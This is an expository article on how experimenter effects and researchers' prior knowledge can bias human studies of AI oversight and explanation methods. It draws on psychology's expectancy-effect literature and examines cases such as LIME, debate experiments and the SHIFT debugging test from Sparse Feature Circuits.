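# Experimenter effects in studies of human oversight and explanation methods for AI

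## How oversight and explanation methods are tested on people, and where the researcher enters

In human oversight of an AI system, a person, called the overseer, inspects the system's output or inner workings and judges or corrects it. In some experiments, a program takes the overseer's place. An oversight method is any procedure or tool meant to help an overseer, such as a chat window for questioning a model, a staged argument between two models, or an explanation. In this field, an explanation usually shows which parts of an input drove a model's decision. Researchers test an oversight method by giving it to people and measuring how well they judge the system with its help, or how much they improve the system.

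Explanation methods for AI are rarely tested on people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a human study in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%. Most of the field scores explanations by computation alone, for example by removing the features that an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's prediction degrades. The field therefore relies heavily on the few tests with people, and the researchers who run them often built the method, picked the errors or wrote the test questions themselves.

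### Three kinds of study

In interactive debugging, a person inspects explanations of a model and says what is wrong, and the researchers (or an automatic routine) change the model accordingly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested LIME this way. LIME approximates a complicated classifier with a simple one near a single input, then lists the words or image regions that mattered most there. The classifier they used sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The posts contain headers and author names that reveal the topic only in that collection. Such features are spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but are not what the model is supposed to use.

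Ten crowdworkers each looked at explanations of ten posts and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier once per worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They showed each new classifier to five more workers, retrained in the same way, and repeated this round once, ending with 250 classifiers. They tested these on a new collection of web pages about the two topics, which the workers had not been told about. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each classifier took about eleven minutes of human work.

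Tests of explanation usefulness leave the model unchanged and measure whether people understand or judge it better with an explanation than without. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created spurious cues, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and trained image classifiers to rely on them. They then asked 200 participants how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the model's predictions. The researchers also told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had been told about the cues and had TCAV, a tool that measures how strongly a prediction depends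 on a concept the user names in advance.

Other studies of this kind use forward simulation, in which participants predict what the model will decide. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time-series plots. Each plot had highlighting that overlapped with the region that determined the answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and even at 100% only some did much better than chance.

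Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks where they know or can do more than the supervisor. It is hard to study because someone still has to know the right answer to score the result. Researchers usually address this with sandwiching, in which non-experts oversee a model more capable than they are, and researchers then score the results using experts' judgments or known answers. For example, people without medical training could try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and doctors could grade the advice. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial of this design with exam questions and a chat assistant. They reported that people using the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did without it.

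Debate is an oversight method in which two informed parties argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one informed party, the consultant. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment with human judges. The researchers recruited 507 people online and divided them among five procedures. They wrote the questions by hand, about little-known scientific and technical developments. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

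### Shared parts and the roles behind them

All these studies have a model, its faults, an overseer, a tool, a comparison condition, a test set and a score. A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is small enough to illustrate every part. The model told wolves from huskies by relying on snow, because the researchers had picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. This is a planted fault, which the researchers introduced on purpose, whereas the newsgroup headers are a natural fault, which arose by itself.

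The overseers were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and the tool was again LIME. The study compared the students' answers before and after they saw explanations. The model classified eight of the ten test photographs correctly, but got one husky on snow and one wolf without snow wrong. The study counted how many students trusted the model and how many named snow or the background as a feature it might be using. After the explanations, the first number fell from 10 to 3 and the second rose from 12 to 25.

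Somebody chose each of these parts, and the choosing comes with knowledge.

| Role | What its holder knows | What its holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool builder | Which errors the tool displays well and which it misses | How the tool works and which examples it shows |
| Chooser of faults | What is wrong with the model | How visible the fault is, and whether the tool can display it at all |
| Overseer | Anything learned beforehand about the model, the fault or the hypothesis | The judgement or correction, and when to stop looking |
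| Instructor of participants | Usually the condition and the hypothesis | What participants hear about the model, its reliability and their task |
| Builder of the test set | Which items expose the fault | How much a given correction is worth |
| Scorer | Often, which condition an answer came from | Whether an ambiguous answer counts |
| Analyst | How the result looks under different analyses | Which exclusions, comparisons and statistical tests to report |

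In the husky experiment, the researchers built the tool, planted the fault and picked the photographs, while students acted as overseers and three independent evaluators did part of the scoring. Other studies often divide these roles differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 debugging studies of language-processing models. By their classification, seven studies took feedback from participants the researchers selected, three from crowdworkers and four from simulations. One did not report where its feedback came from.

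An author-overseer is a member of the research team who serves as an overseer in the team's own study. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that one person can both develop a model and give feedback on it. They advise leaving feedback to developers or to experts on the team where possible, because explanations of a buggy model can damage end users' trust. This advice seems sensible for repairing a product, but it is risky for testing whether a debugging tool works, since the overseer may already know what the tool is supposed to reveal.

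### Experimenter effects, and biases that belong to the overseer

An experimenter effect is any change in a study's result that comes from who runs it, what they know or what they want. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, divide investigators' biases into those that alter how participants respond and those that affect only what the investigator perceives, records or concludes. Expectancy effects belong to the first group, because the researcher's expectation changes how participants behave. Observer bias belongs to the second, because the expectation changes what the researcher records or how an answer is scored. Demand characteristics are cues that participants use to guess what the study is meant to show, and participants may adapt to them.

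Two hypothetical cases based on the husky experiment illustrate the difference between an expectancy effect and observer bias, though neither is evidence of what happened in the actual experiment. Suppose the person running a session expects the explanations to work and unintentionally looks more encouraging when a student starts talking about the background. The student says more and eventually mentions the snow. This is an expectancy effect, because the experimenter's expectation has changed the student's behaviour. Now suppose a student writes "the pale area at the bottom" both before and after seeing the explanations, and a scorer who hopes the explanations work counts it as snow only the second time. This is observer bias, because only the scoring has changed.

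Demand characteristics can influence participants even when nobody in the room hopes for a particular result. The students answered the same three questions before and after seeing explanations, and could reasonably infer that their second answers should differ from their first. A printed questionnaire would give the same cue. The broad term, experimenter effects, also covers influences that fit none of the narrower terms. For example, if the builders of a tool that highlights image regions choose to test it on a fault located in one region, their knowledge has affected the result before any participant arrives.

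Different experimenter effects need different remedies. Masking, also called blinding, means keeping someone unaware of the condition, the fault or the hypothesis. Masking the scorer addresses observer bias but does not remove the influence of an encouraging look or repeated questions. Ribeiro and colleagues used the majority verdict of three evaluators, which guards against one person's odd reading. They do not state whether the evaluators knew which answers came after the explanations, and a majority vote would not correct a bias that all three shared. Adding participants would not correct it either. Rosnow and Rosenthal explain that random errors tend to cancel when many measurements are averaged, while systematic errors remain because they shift the measurements in the same direction.

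Overseers' own biases are distinct from experimenter effects. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two in *Confirmation bias*. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to give too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An oversight method has to work for people with these biases, so a study should measure their influence and should not remove it from the sample.

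Recchia and colleagues measured how much people deferred to a language model. Their 192 participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and questioned it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This method reduced deference. The group that read the arguments moved towards the model's own answer by 1.07 in log-odds, against 1.60 for the others, although its overall accuracy was not reliably better.

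The two sorts of bias overlap somewhat. How far participants defer to the model presumably depends on what the instructor tells them about its reliability. An author who serves as the overseer and sees what she hopes to see in her own tool's output shows both confirmation bias and an experimenter effect, since an overseer from another team would have had different hopes.

### What a measured gain is made of

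Suppose a study reports that overseers did better with a method than without it. As a first approximation, the improvement is a sum:

**measured gain = gain from the method + gain from the overseer's extra knowledge + gain from the choice of faults and test items + gain from unequal effort and scoring**

Only the first term is what the study is about. The others can be negative, and each can be large.

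Extra knowledge may be about the fault or just about the subject. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data of Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the assistant went beyond one turn. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can let a human and a model together outscore either one alone without anyone catching the model in an error. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, which used questions meant to be hard for people without specialist knowledge, assisted participants scored 71% and the model alone 75%. Baer and colleagues addressed the effect of subject knowledge by using artificial plots, about which nobody has prior knowledge.

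In the newsgroup study, the choice of test items determined which classifier scored higher. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the original classifier with one trained on data from which someone had removed many of the misleading features by hand. The original scored higher on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on the web pages (57.3% to 69.0%). The web pages are surely the better choice if the aim is a classifier that works outside the newsgroups, but the researchers still chose and assembled them.

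Effort is hard to keep equal across groups. In the same study, workers who saw posts chosen to cover many important words produced better classifiers than workers who saw random posts. They also deleted more words, an average of 200 per classifier compared with 157. The paper attributes the better classifiers to the better coverage, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing better words to delete from the effect of deleting more.

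Researchers have similar freedom in choosing how to score the results. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate judges happened to start about ten points below the consultancy judges, so debate leads by about 19 points in improvement but only about 9 in final accuracy.

A good comparison condition removes the last three terms by subtraction. Similar overseers with the same information spend the same time on the same faults and items, with and without the method, and the same masked scorer marks their answers. Whatever these shared factors contribute then cancels out when the two conditions are compared. The cancellation is exact only if the terms are additive, and they can interact.

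The ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected show how. The median rating of the faulty model was 4 among participants who had no explanation, whether or not they knew about possible cues. It was 3 with TCAV alone, and 2 with TCAV and the knowledge together. Write $R(t,k)$ for the rating, with $t=1$ if participants have the tool and $k=1$ if they have the knowledge. The total drop then splits into three parts:

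$$R(0,0)-R(1,1) = \underbrace{1}_{\text{tool alone}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{knowledge alone}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The tool adds one point for people who do not know what to look for and two points for people who do. The extra point requires both the tool and the knowledge, so it cannot be attributed to either alone. A study that used only informed overseers would report the two-point gain.

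Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Informed participants also gave the sound model a median rating of 3, while uninformed participants gave it a 4, both with TCAV and with no explanation. With TCAV, the ratings of the sound and faulty models therefore differed by only one point in each group, and some of the informed participants' apparently better detection may have been general suspicion.

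## Evidence that experimenters' expectations change what subjects do

Psychologists have tested for expectancy effects since the late 1950s, usually by telling some experimenters to expect one result and others to expect the opposite. Both groups give the same task to the same kind of subjects, and the psychologists compare how the subjects behave. A researcher who runs sessions with a debugging tool she built already has such an expectation, and to design her study she needs to know how much it could change the result. The literature offers an estimate, but it is less certain than readers might assume from its fame.

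### Rosenthal's rats

Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published the most famous of these experiments in 1963. As Rosnow and Rosenthal describe it, a dozen students at the University of North Dakota taught rats to run a maze with the help of visual cues. The researchers handed out ordinary rats at random, but told half of the students that their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and the other half that theirs were "maze-dull". The supposedly bright rats learned significantly better. Rosenthal and Reed Lawson then found the same pattern at Ohio State University, using Skinner boxes (chambers in which an animal learns to work for a reward) instead of a maze.

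The experiment had only twelve students, and the planted belief varied from student to student, so it compared six students with six others, however many rats each of them ran. With groups that small, a conventional two-sided test reaches significance only if the students' averages differ by about 1.3 standard deviations. If the true effect is modest, any significant result will therefore exaggerate it. *The experimenter as a source of bias*, Bishop's textbook chapter on intervention studies, concludes that the study "does not stand up to scrutiny" because it had so few students and its results are not robust by present statistical standards.

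It is also unclear whether the students' beliefs changed how the rats performed or only how the students judged them. Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that neither rat study showed any sign of falsified results, and they conclude that the expectations affected the rats' performance. But a student can honestly misjudge a run. Bishop describes the same finding as students giving a biased evaluation of the rats, which would make it observer bias.

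Barber and Silver attacked Rosenthal's methods in 1968 in "Fact, fiction, and the experimenter bias effect". Bishop complains that psychologists have largely forgotten this critique, while the story of the rats still appears in undergraduate textbooks. Holtz (2021), in *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement*, recounts that Barber and others also repeated Rosenthal's experiments with new participants and materials, and that most of these replications gave non-significant results. Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly, and that the replications taken together still suggested an effect.

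He had a point, because a small study will usually miss a modest effect. But his own first studies were also small, which makes the large effects they found unreliable. The disagreement continued after the 1960s. Rosenthal and Fode had also run a version with people, in which student experimenters asked participants to rate how successful the faces in photographs looked. The experimenters got the ratings they had been led to expect. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups rerun that experiment with two sets of expectations and found no sign of a difference.

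### The average of 345 studies

*Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) combined 345 experiments from eight areas of research. *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research* (Harris and Rosenthal) reports that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33 between what the experimenter expected and what the subject did. This corresponds to a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.70. If scores follow a normal curve, 76% of the group expected to score higher would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if expectation made no difference.

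The pooled result is good evidence that some expectancy effects exist. In the typical research area, 39% of the studies found a significant effect in the predicted direction, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Researchers may have left failed studies unpublished, but Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unpublished null results to bring the combined evidence down to the edge of significance. That calculation assumes that the missing studies average out at zero and that the published analyses are sound, but the margin is wide.

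An effect of 0.70 is probably too large to plan for. The 65,000 studies bear on whether the effect is zero everywhere, and far fewer missing studies could shrink the average. Rosnow and Rosenthal report a median effect of 0.38 in doctoral dissertations, against 0.82 in all other studies. Dissertations are easier to find than other unpublished work and less likely to disappear when the result is null. Among studies with specific controls against cheating and recording errors, the median was 0.48. Part of the overall average therefore probably reflects selective publication, and part reflects errors in what experimenters wrote down.

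The average also covers very different tasks. Mean effects ranged from 0.14 in laboratory interviews and 0.17 in reaction-time studies to 1.05 in perceptual judgements and 1.73 in animal learning. None of the research areas corresponds to overseeing an AI system. The closest are perhaps studies of learning and ability (0.54) and studies of person perception (0.55), in which participants judge ambiguous material such as the photographs.

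Another difficulty is that a planted belief may be weaker than a real one. In a school experiment, Rosenthal and the headteacher Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to bloom intellectually. They had picked these pupils, about a fifth of each class, at random. Eight months later, the pupils had gained more in IQ than their classmates. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that Stephen Raudenbush and Anthony Bryk later analysed 18 randomised replications and found that the effect was less likely where the teacher already knew the pupils. Teachers presumably trusted their own impressions over a stranger's test. The developer of an explanation tool has months of experience with it, so her expectations may be harder to change than those a psychologist plants during an experiment.

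### Two modern tests

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of experimenters' beliefs while repeating a famous study. In 1996, John Bargh and two colleagues had reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age, an exposure psychologists call a prime. The person who timed the walk did not know which students had seen the words. The article did not say whether the experimenter who handed out the sentences knew, and Doyen and colleagues found that an experimenter could tell the condition by glancing at the sheet.

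Their first experiment removed that opportunity and timed the walk with hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Four experimenters tested 120 students, who received the sentences in sealed envelopes. Students who had seen the words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In the second experiment, ten new experimenters tested five students each. The researchers told half the experimenters that the words would slow people down and the other half that they would speed people up. They also made each student's condition obvious to the experimenter. The sensors ran as before, but the researchers described them as unreliable and asked the experimenters to use a stopwatch as well. Each walk was therefore timed twice, and the experimenter could not change the sensor time by pressing a button early or late.

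| What the experimenters expected of students who saw the words | Extra time they took, by sensor | Extra time they took, by stopwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | +0.43 s | +0.52 s |
| Faster walking | +0.06 s | −0.63 s |

The two columns separate an expectancy effect from observer bias. When experimenters expected slow walking, the students who had seen the words did walk more slowly. When experimenters expected fast walking, the students' behaviour did not change, and the 0.63-second difference appeared only in the stopwatch times. A study that relied on stopwatches would have reported strong effects in opposite directions in the two groups.

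The experiment is a limited guide to the size of the problem for several reasons. The researchers went to great lengths to instil the beliefs. They spent an hour briefing and persuading each experimenter, and the first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who acted as predicted. Only five experimenters held each belief. The expectation had an effect in only one direction, so Doyen and colleagues do not call it a pure self-fulfilling prophecy. They suggest that the words and the experimenter's behaviour had to point the same way.

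The spread of the walking times is also puzzling. The standard deviations were 1.1 and 2.2 seconds in the first experiment but only 0.3 to 0.6 in the second, over the same distance and with similar students, and the paper does not explain why. If the times had varied as much as in the first experiment, a difference of 0.43 seconds would have been about a quarter of a standard deviation, far too small to detect with 25 students. The result is suggestive, but its effect size is not a sound basis for designing other studies.

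Doyen and colleagues showed that experimenters' expectations can produce a finding like Bargh's, but not that they produced his 1996 result. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), Bargh replied that his experimenters had not known the condition or the hypothesis. If he was right, their expectations cannot explain his result. The original effect may also have been a fluke or an overestimate. Replication Index pooled 15 tests of the same prime published up to 2012, corrected for selective publication, and estimated an effect of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71.

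*The role of experimenter belief in social priming* (Gilder and Heerey, 2018) began with a double-blind experiment, in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which condition. A computer assigned each participant the role of "boss" or "employee", and the role had no detectable effect on a later test of attention. Four further experiments varied the prime and the experimenter's belief independently. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, the experimenter entered a condition, high power or low power, into the computer and assumed that the participant would get it, but half the time the computer assigned the opposite one.

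Combining the experimenter's belief with the actual prime gives four conditions, so the effects of the two can be separated. In all four experiments, participants behaved in line with the prime the experimenter believed they had received, not the one they had actually received. The tasks were choosing between abstract and concrete descriptions of an action, sorting words at speed, taking risks, and a test of approach behaviour. Participants also rated their experimenter as more friendly, attractive and trustworthy when the experimenter believed they were in the high-power group. The experimenters evidently behaved differently depending on their beliefs, although the ratings do not show exactly what they did.

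Gilder and Heerey preregistered the work, and four results in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. However, all four come from the same laboratory and the same kind of prime, and the researchers caution that their findings do not invalidate earlier priming research. If the prime does little or nothing, even a weak effect of experimenters' beliefs will exceed it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how it would compare with the effect of a tool that really helps.

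Readers of a published study can rarely tell whether it had the same risk. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, coded 346 experiments from two leading psychology journals. Excluding online studies, most of the articles did not make clear whether an experimenter was present during the session.

### Little variance between experimenters

The best evidence to the contrary comes from physiology, where experimenters often touch participants, for example to attach sensors, and so have plenty of opportunity to influence them. *Controlling the uncontrolled* (Thorson, Mendes and West, 2020) analysed nine data sets with 1,341 participants and 160 experimenters. It found that little or none of the variation in physiological reactivity, meaning how strongly a participant's body responds to a task, depended on which experimenter the participant had met.

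With 160 experimenters, this is a far broader sample of researchers than the ten or twelve in the experiments on rats and walking speed. It is a good reason not to assume that every experimenter leaves a large mark on every measurement. But bodily responses are harder to adjust to someone else's wishes than ratings or guesses are, and an overseer's verdict on a model is much more like a rating. There is also a statistical reason why this finding can be true alongside a serious expectancy effect. Suppose participant $i$ meets experimenter $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is 1 if the participant works with the oversight method and 0 if not. The participant's score can be written as

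$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_j + (\tau + b + v_j)\,T_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score without the method and $\tau$ is the method's true benefit. Experimenter $j$'s influence on everyone she tests is $u_j$, the bias in favour of the method that all the experimenters share is $b$, experimenter $j$'s departure from $b$ is $v_j$, and $e_{ij}$ is chance.

An analysis of differences between experimenters can estimate how much $u_j$ and $v_j$ vary, but it cannot detect $b$. If everyone on a team hopes that the tool works and conveys that hope equally well, the experimenters do not differ, and the tool's estimated benefit is $\tau + b$. The walking experiment shows hints of both kinds of influence. Even students who had not seen the words about old age took half a second longer with the experimenters who expected slowness (6.52 seconds versus 6.01). That kind of influence affects both conditions,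 so it cancels when they are compared.

When an instructor who knows the condition meets participants in person, it seems reasonable to guard against a bias of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to the figures for dissertations and for studies with controls against recording errors. This estimate may be too high, because those experiments were designed to produce strong expectations and the physiological evidence also suggests a smaller effect. For a team that has spent a year on its tool, it may be too low.

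A bias of this size is more likely to produce a false positive in a larger study. Klein and colleagues note that larger samples can detect small effects that come from the experimenter's expectations rather than the process under study. If an oversight method has no effect and there is a shared bias of 0.4, a conventional test with 25 participants in each group would give a false positive about 28% of the time. With 100 in each group this rises to about 80%, and with 400 a false positive is nearly certain.

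### How an expectation reaches a subject

An experimenter's expectation affects subjects only if it changes how the experimenter behaves and that change affects what the subjects do. Harris and Rosenthal treat these as two separate links, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, an instructor may smile more at people who are using her tool, but this may not help them find more errors.

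Of the ways experimenters might convey their expectations, tone of voice and gesture have the most direct evidence. In the photograph experiments, all the experimenters read out the same instructions, so the wording could not have carried their expectations. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that a screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect. John Adair and J. S. Epstein recorded experimenters with different expectations reading the instructions, then played only the tapes to new participants. The recordings shifted the ratings as much as the live sessions had. In a study of tone lengths by E. J. Zoble and R. S. Lehman, either sound or sight alone was enough to produce the effect. Participants limited to one of the two may have paid closer attention to it.

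Experimenters may also convey their expectations through their pace. Doyen and colleagues suspect that experimenters who expected slow walking moved and spoke more slowly, and that students unconsciously copied them, but they did not test this. Timing matters more in classrooms, where teachers give pupils more time to answer if they expect them to do well. In Rosenthal's account, teachers also teach those pupils more material, give them different feedback, and treat them more warmly. Extra help and encouragement seem the most worrying channels for oversight research. If an instructor patiently explains a tool to one group but only reads the control group its instructions, she changes how well the two groups can do the task, even if no participant suspects what she hopes to find.

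An experimenter can also pass on her own judgement of the material. Across ten experiments with 161 student experimenters and 900 participants, Rosnow and Rosenthal report an average correlation of about 0.15 between the experimenters' initial ratings of photographs and their participants' later ratings. This influence is weak, but someone who has studied a model's fault for weeks has a much firmer opinion about it than a student has about a photograph.

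These influences may grow during a study. Rosnow and Rosenthal suggest that experimenters gradually learn from participants' responses how to influence them, without meaning to, and that early results can affect how experimenters treat later participants.

Moving a study online removes some of these channels and changes the form of others. When the researcher is her own subject, nobody else is there to read her face or voice, but her expectations can directly affect her effort and judgement.

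| Channel | Online study without live contact | Researcher as her own subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and gesture | Only in narrated or filmed instructions | None |
| Pace and timing | Time limits and the speed at which pages advance | How long she looks before she gives up |
| Extra help | A better tutorial for one condition, or fuller replies to messages | What she remembers from building the tool or the model |
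| Encouragement and feedback | Feedback messages, and decisions about whose work earns a bonus | Her own view of whether the results are going well |
| The experimenter's own judgement | Worked examples that reveal what she finds suspicious | No separation between her judgement and the subject's |

The main advantage of an online study is that it treats everyone in a condition alike. Klein and colleagues quote Rosenthal's remark that somebody still has to program the computer and thereby influences the output, but that unplanned differences in treatment disappear. Any remaining influence is in the instructions and the code, which a referee can read. A team gets this benefit only if it has no live contact with participants. Heerey and Gilder (2017), in *Experimenter Belief Significantly Influences Participant Behavior after a Short Pre-Experiment Interaction*, found that a scripted conversation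 at the start of a computerised experiment was enough for the experimenter's belief to affect the results. An onboarding call before an online debugging task could have the same effect. The Association for Psychological Science recommends training participants by video, which helps if both groups hear the same recording. If each group has a separate video narrated by the tool's author, the videos could convey her expectations, just as Adair and Epstein's tapes did.

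The experiments in this literature do not estimate how much expectations affect a researcher who serves as her own subject, because they all separate the person who holds the expectation from the person whose behaviour is measured. Her expectations can affect her behaviour even without face-to-face cues, because when she inspects explanations from her own tool, she knows what she hopes to find and can keep looking until she finds it. She may spend ten minutes on an odd-looking feature when she is using the tool and two when she is not, but a log of her final corrections would show only that she corrected more errors with the tool.

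## A study in which the authors filled every role: removing gender from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a classifier and then acted as the overseers who removed it. In their debugging method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a person reads through the internal parts that a classifier relies on and switches off those that have nothing to do with its task. The team released its code and data, and other researchers have since examined the test in detail, so readers can tell quite precisely what the authors' knowledge could have affected.

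### Sparse autoencoder features

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A single position in such a list, a neuron, usually responds to a jumble of unrelated things, so a person who inspects it learns little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

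$$\mathbf{h} = s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + s_n\mathbf{d}_n + \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_n$ are the patterns in the dictionary, called features, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are their strengths in this text, $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remainder that the dictionary does not capture. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any one text.

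Features have no preassigned meaning, so a person guesses what each one means from the passages in which it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One feature in this experiment responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". Another responded to "RN" and "nurse". To switch a feature off, the researchers set its strength to zero and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

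### The experiment

The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. For testing, they used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was linear and used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over all the words of a biography.

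They then looked for the features that mattered most to the classifier. For a biography $x$ with the correct answer $y$, let $m(x) = -\log C(y\mid x)$, where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. The effect of a feature $a$ is the change in $m$ when the feature is off:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a;x) = m(x \mid a=0) - m(x)$$

A large positive value means that the classifier does worse without the feature. The researchers approximated this effect for every feature, averaged it over training biographies and kept the 67 features whose effect exceeded a threshold in either direction.

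The authors read through the 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to telling professors from nurses. They switched those 55 off and tested the classifier on the balanced set. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses with the 55 features still off.

| Classifier (Pythia-70M) | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
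|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 87.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that represents a biography only by its similarity to 20 occupation words, such as "clinic" and "tenure". The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with the correct labels. For the feature skyline, the researchers switched off the 55 features that contributed most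 to predicting gender on the balanced set. The feature skyline therefore replaces human judgement with labels that a user of SHIFT would not have.

Because the four groups are equally large, accuracy on two kinds of biography can be calculated from the table's profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$. It is $P+G-\tfrac12$ on biographies that fit the training pattern and $P-G+\tfrac12$ on those that go against it. The original classifier was right on 99.3% of the first kind and 24.5% of the second. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining brought them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

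SHIFT's gain of 26.6 points therefore combines a loss of about 7 points on male professors and female nurses with a gain of 60 points on female professors and male nurses. The two would cancel out on a test set in which about one biography in ten belonged to the second group. With fewer than that, SHIFT would lower overall accuracy. A balanced set is the right choice for testing whether a classifier still depends on gender, but the size of the reported gain depends on that balance.

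### Who decided what

Marks and colleagues made nearly every decision in the experiment. They had no participants to instruct, which removes one of the usual roles.

| Role | What the authors did | What limited their influence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool builder | Devised SHIFT and trained the autoencoders for Pythia-70M | They trained the autoencoders on general text, without occupation labels |
| Chooser of faults | Made gender a perfect predictor of occupation | Very little, beyond which labels the data set contained |
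| Overseer | Judged the relevance of each feature | They used no labelled data beyond the training biographies |
| Builder of the test set | Drew equal numbers from four groups | The labels came with an existing data set |
| Scorer | Had a program compare predictions with labels | Scoring left no room for interpretation |
| Analyst | Chose the threshold, the layer and the comparison methods | They published code, and reasons for several of the choices |

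Automatic scoring rules out observer bias at that step. The authors' knowledge matters most in the overseer's role, because they presented SHIFT as usable without knowing the unintended signals in advance. Marks and colleagues made this claim in the 2024 preprint, and it also appears in the conference version's section on SHIFT and on the project's web page. But the people who judged the features knew the signal, because they had chosen it.

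The authors stress that they interpreted the features without additional labelled data or even additional biographies. They could still use their knowledge that gender was the spurious cue. Their stated reason for removing the "husband" feature was that it probably contributed to a preference for "the spurious correlate of gender", so the cue was part of their reasoning. But a judge who had never heard of the cue might have reached the same view after reading a few such features, so the stated reason does not show that prior knowledge changed any decision.

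The main text and appendices do not describe any masking or report how many people judged the features, whether they worked independently or how often they disagreed. The authors do acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. Prior knowledge would probably matter most for borderline features. Suppose a feature responds to words about comforting patients' families. A judge who knows that gender is the problem might remove it as a female stereotype, while one who does not know might keep it as a sign of nursing. The experiment may have had few such cases.

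The comparison with neurons also depended on the authors' judgement. They had planned to run SHIFT on neurons instead of features, but found almost none of the neurons interpretable and dropped the plan. Ratings by people outside the team gave this judgement some support. These raters described features and neurons and scored how interpretable they were from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential features in the occupation classifier averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. The raters came from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, which the authors acknowledge affected the ratings. Nobody asked the raters whether a feature was relevant to occupation, so their ratings can't be used to check the 55 decisions.

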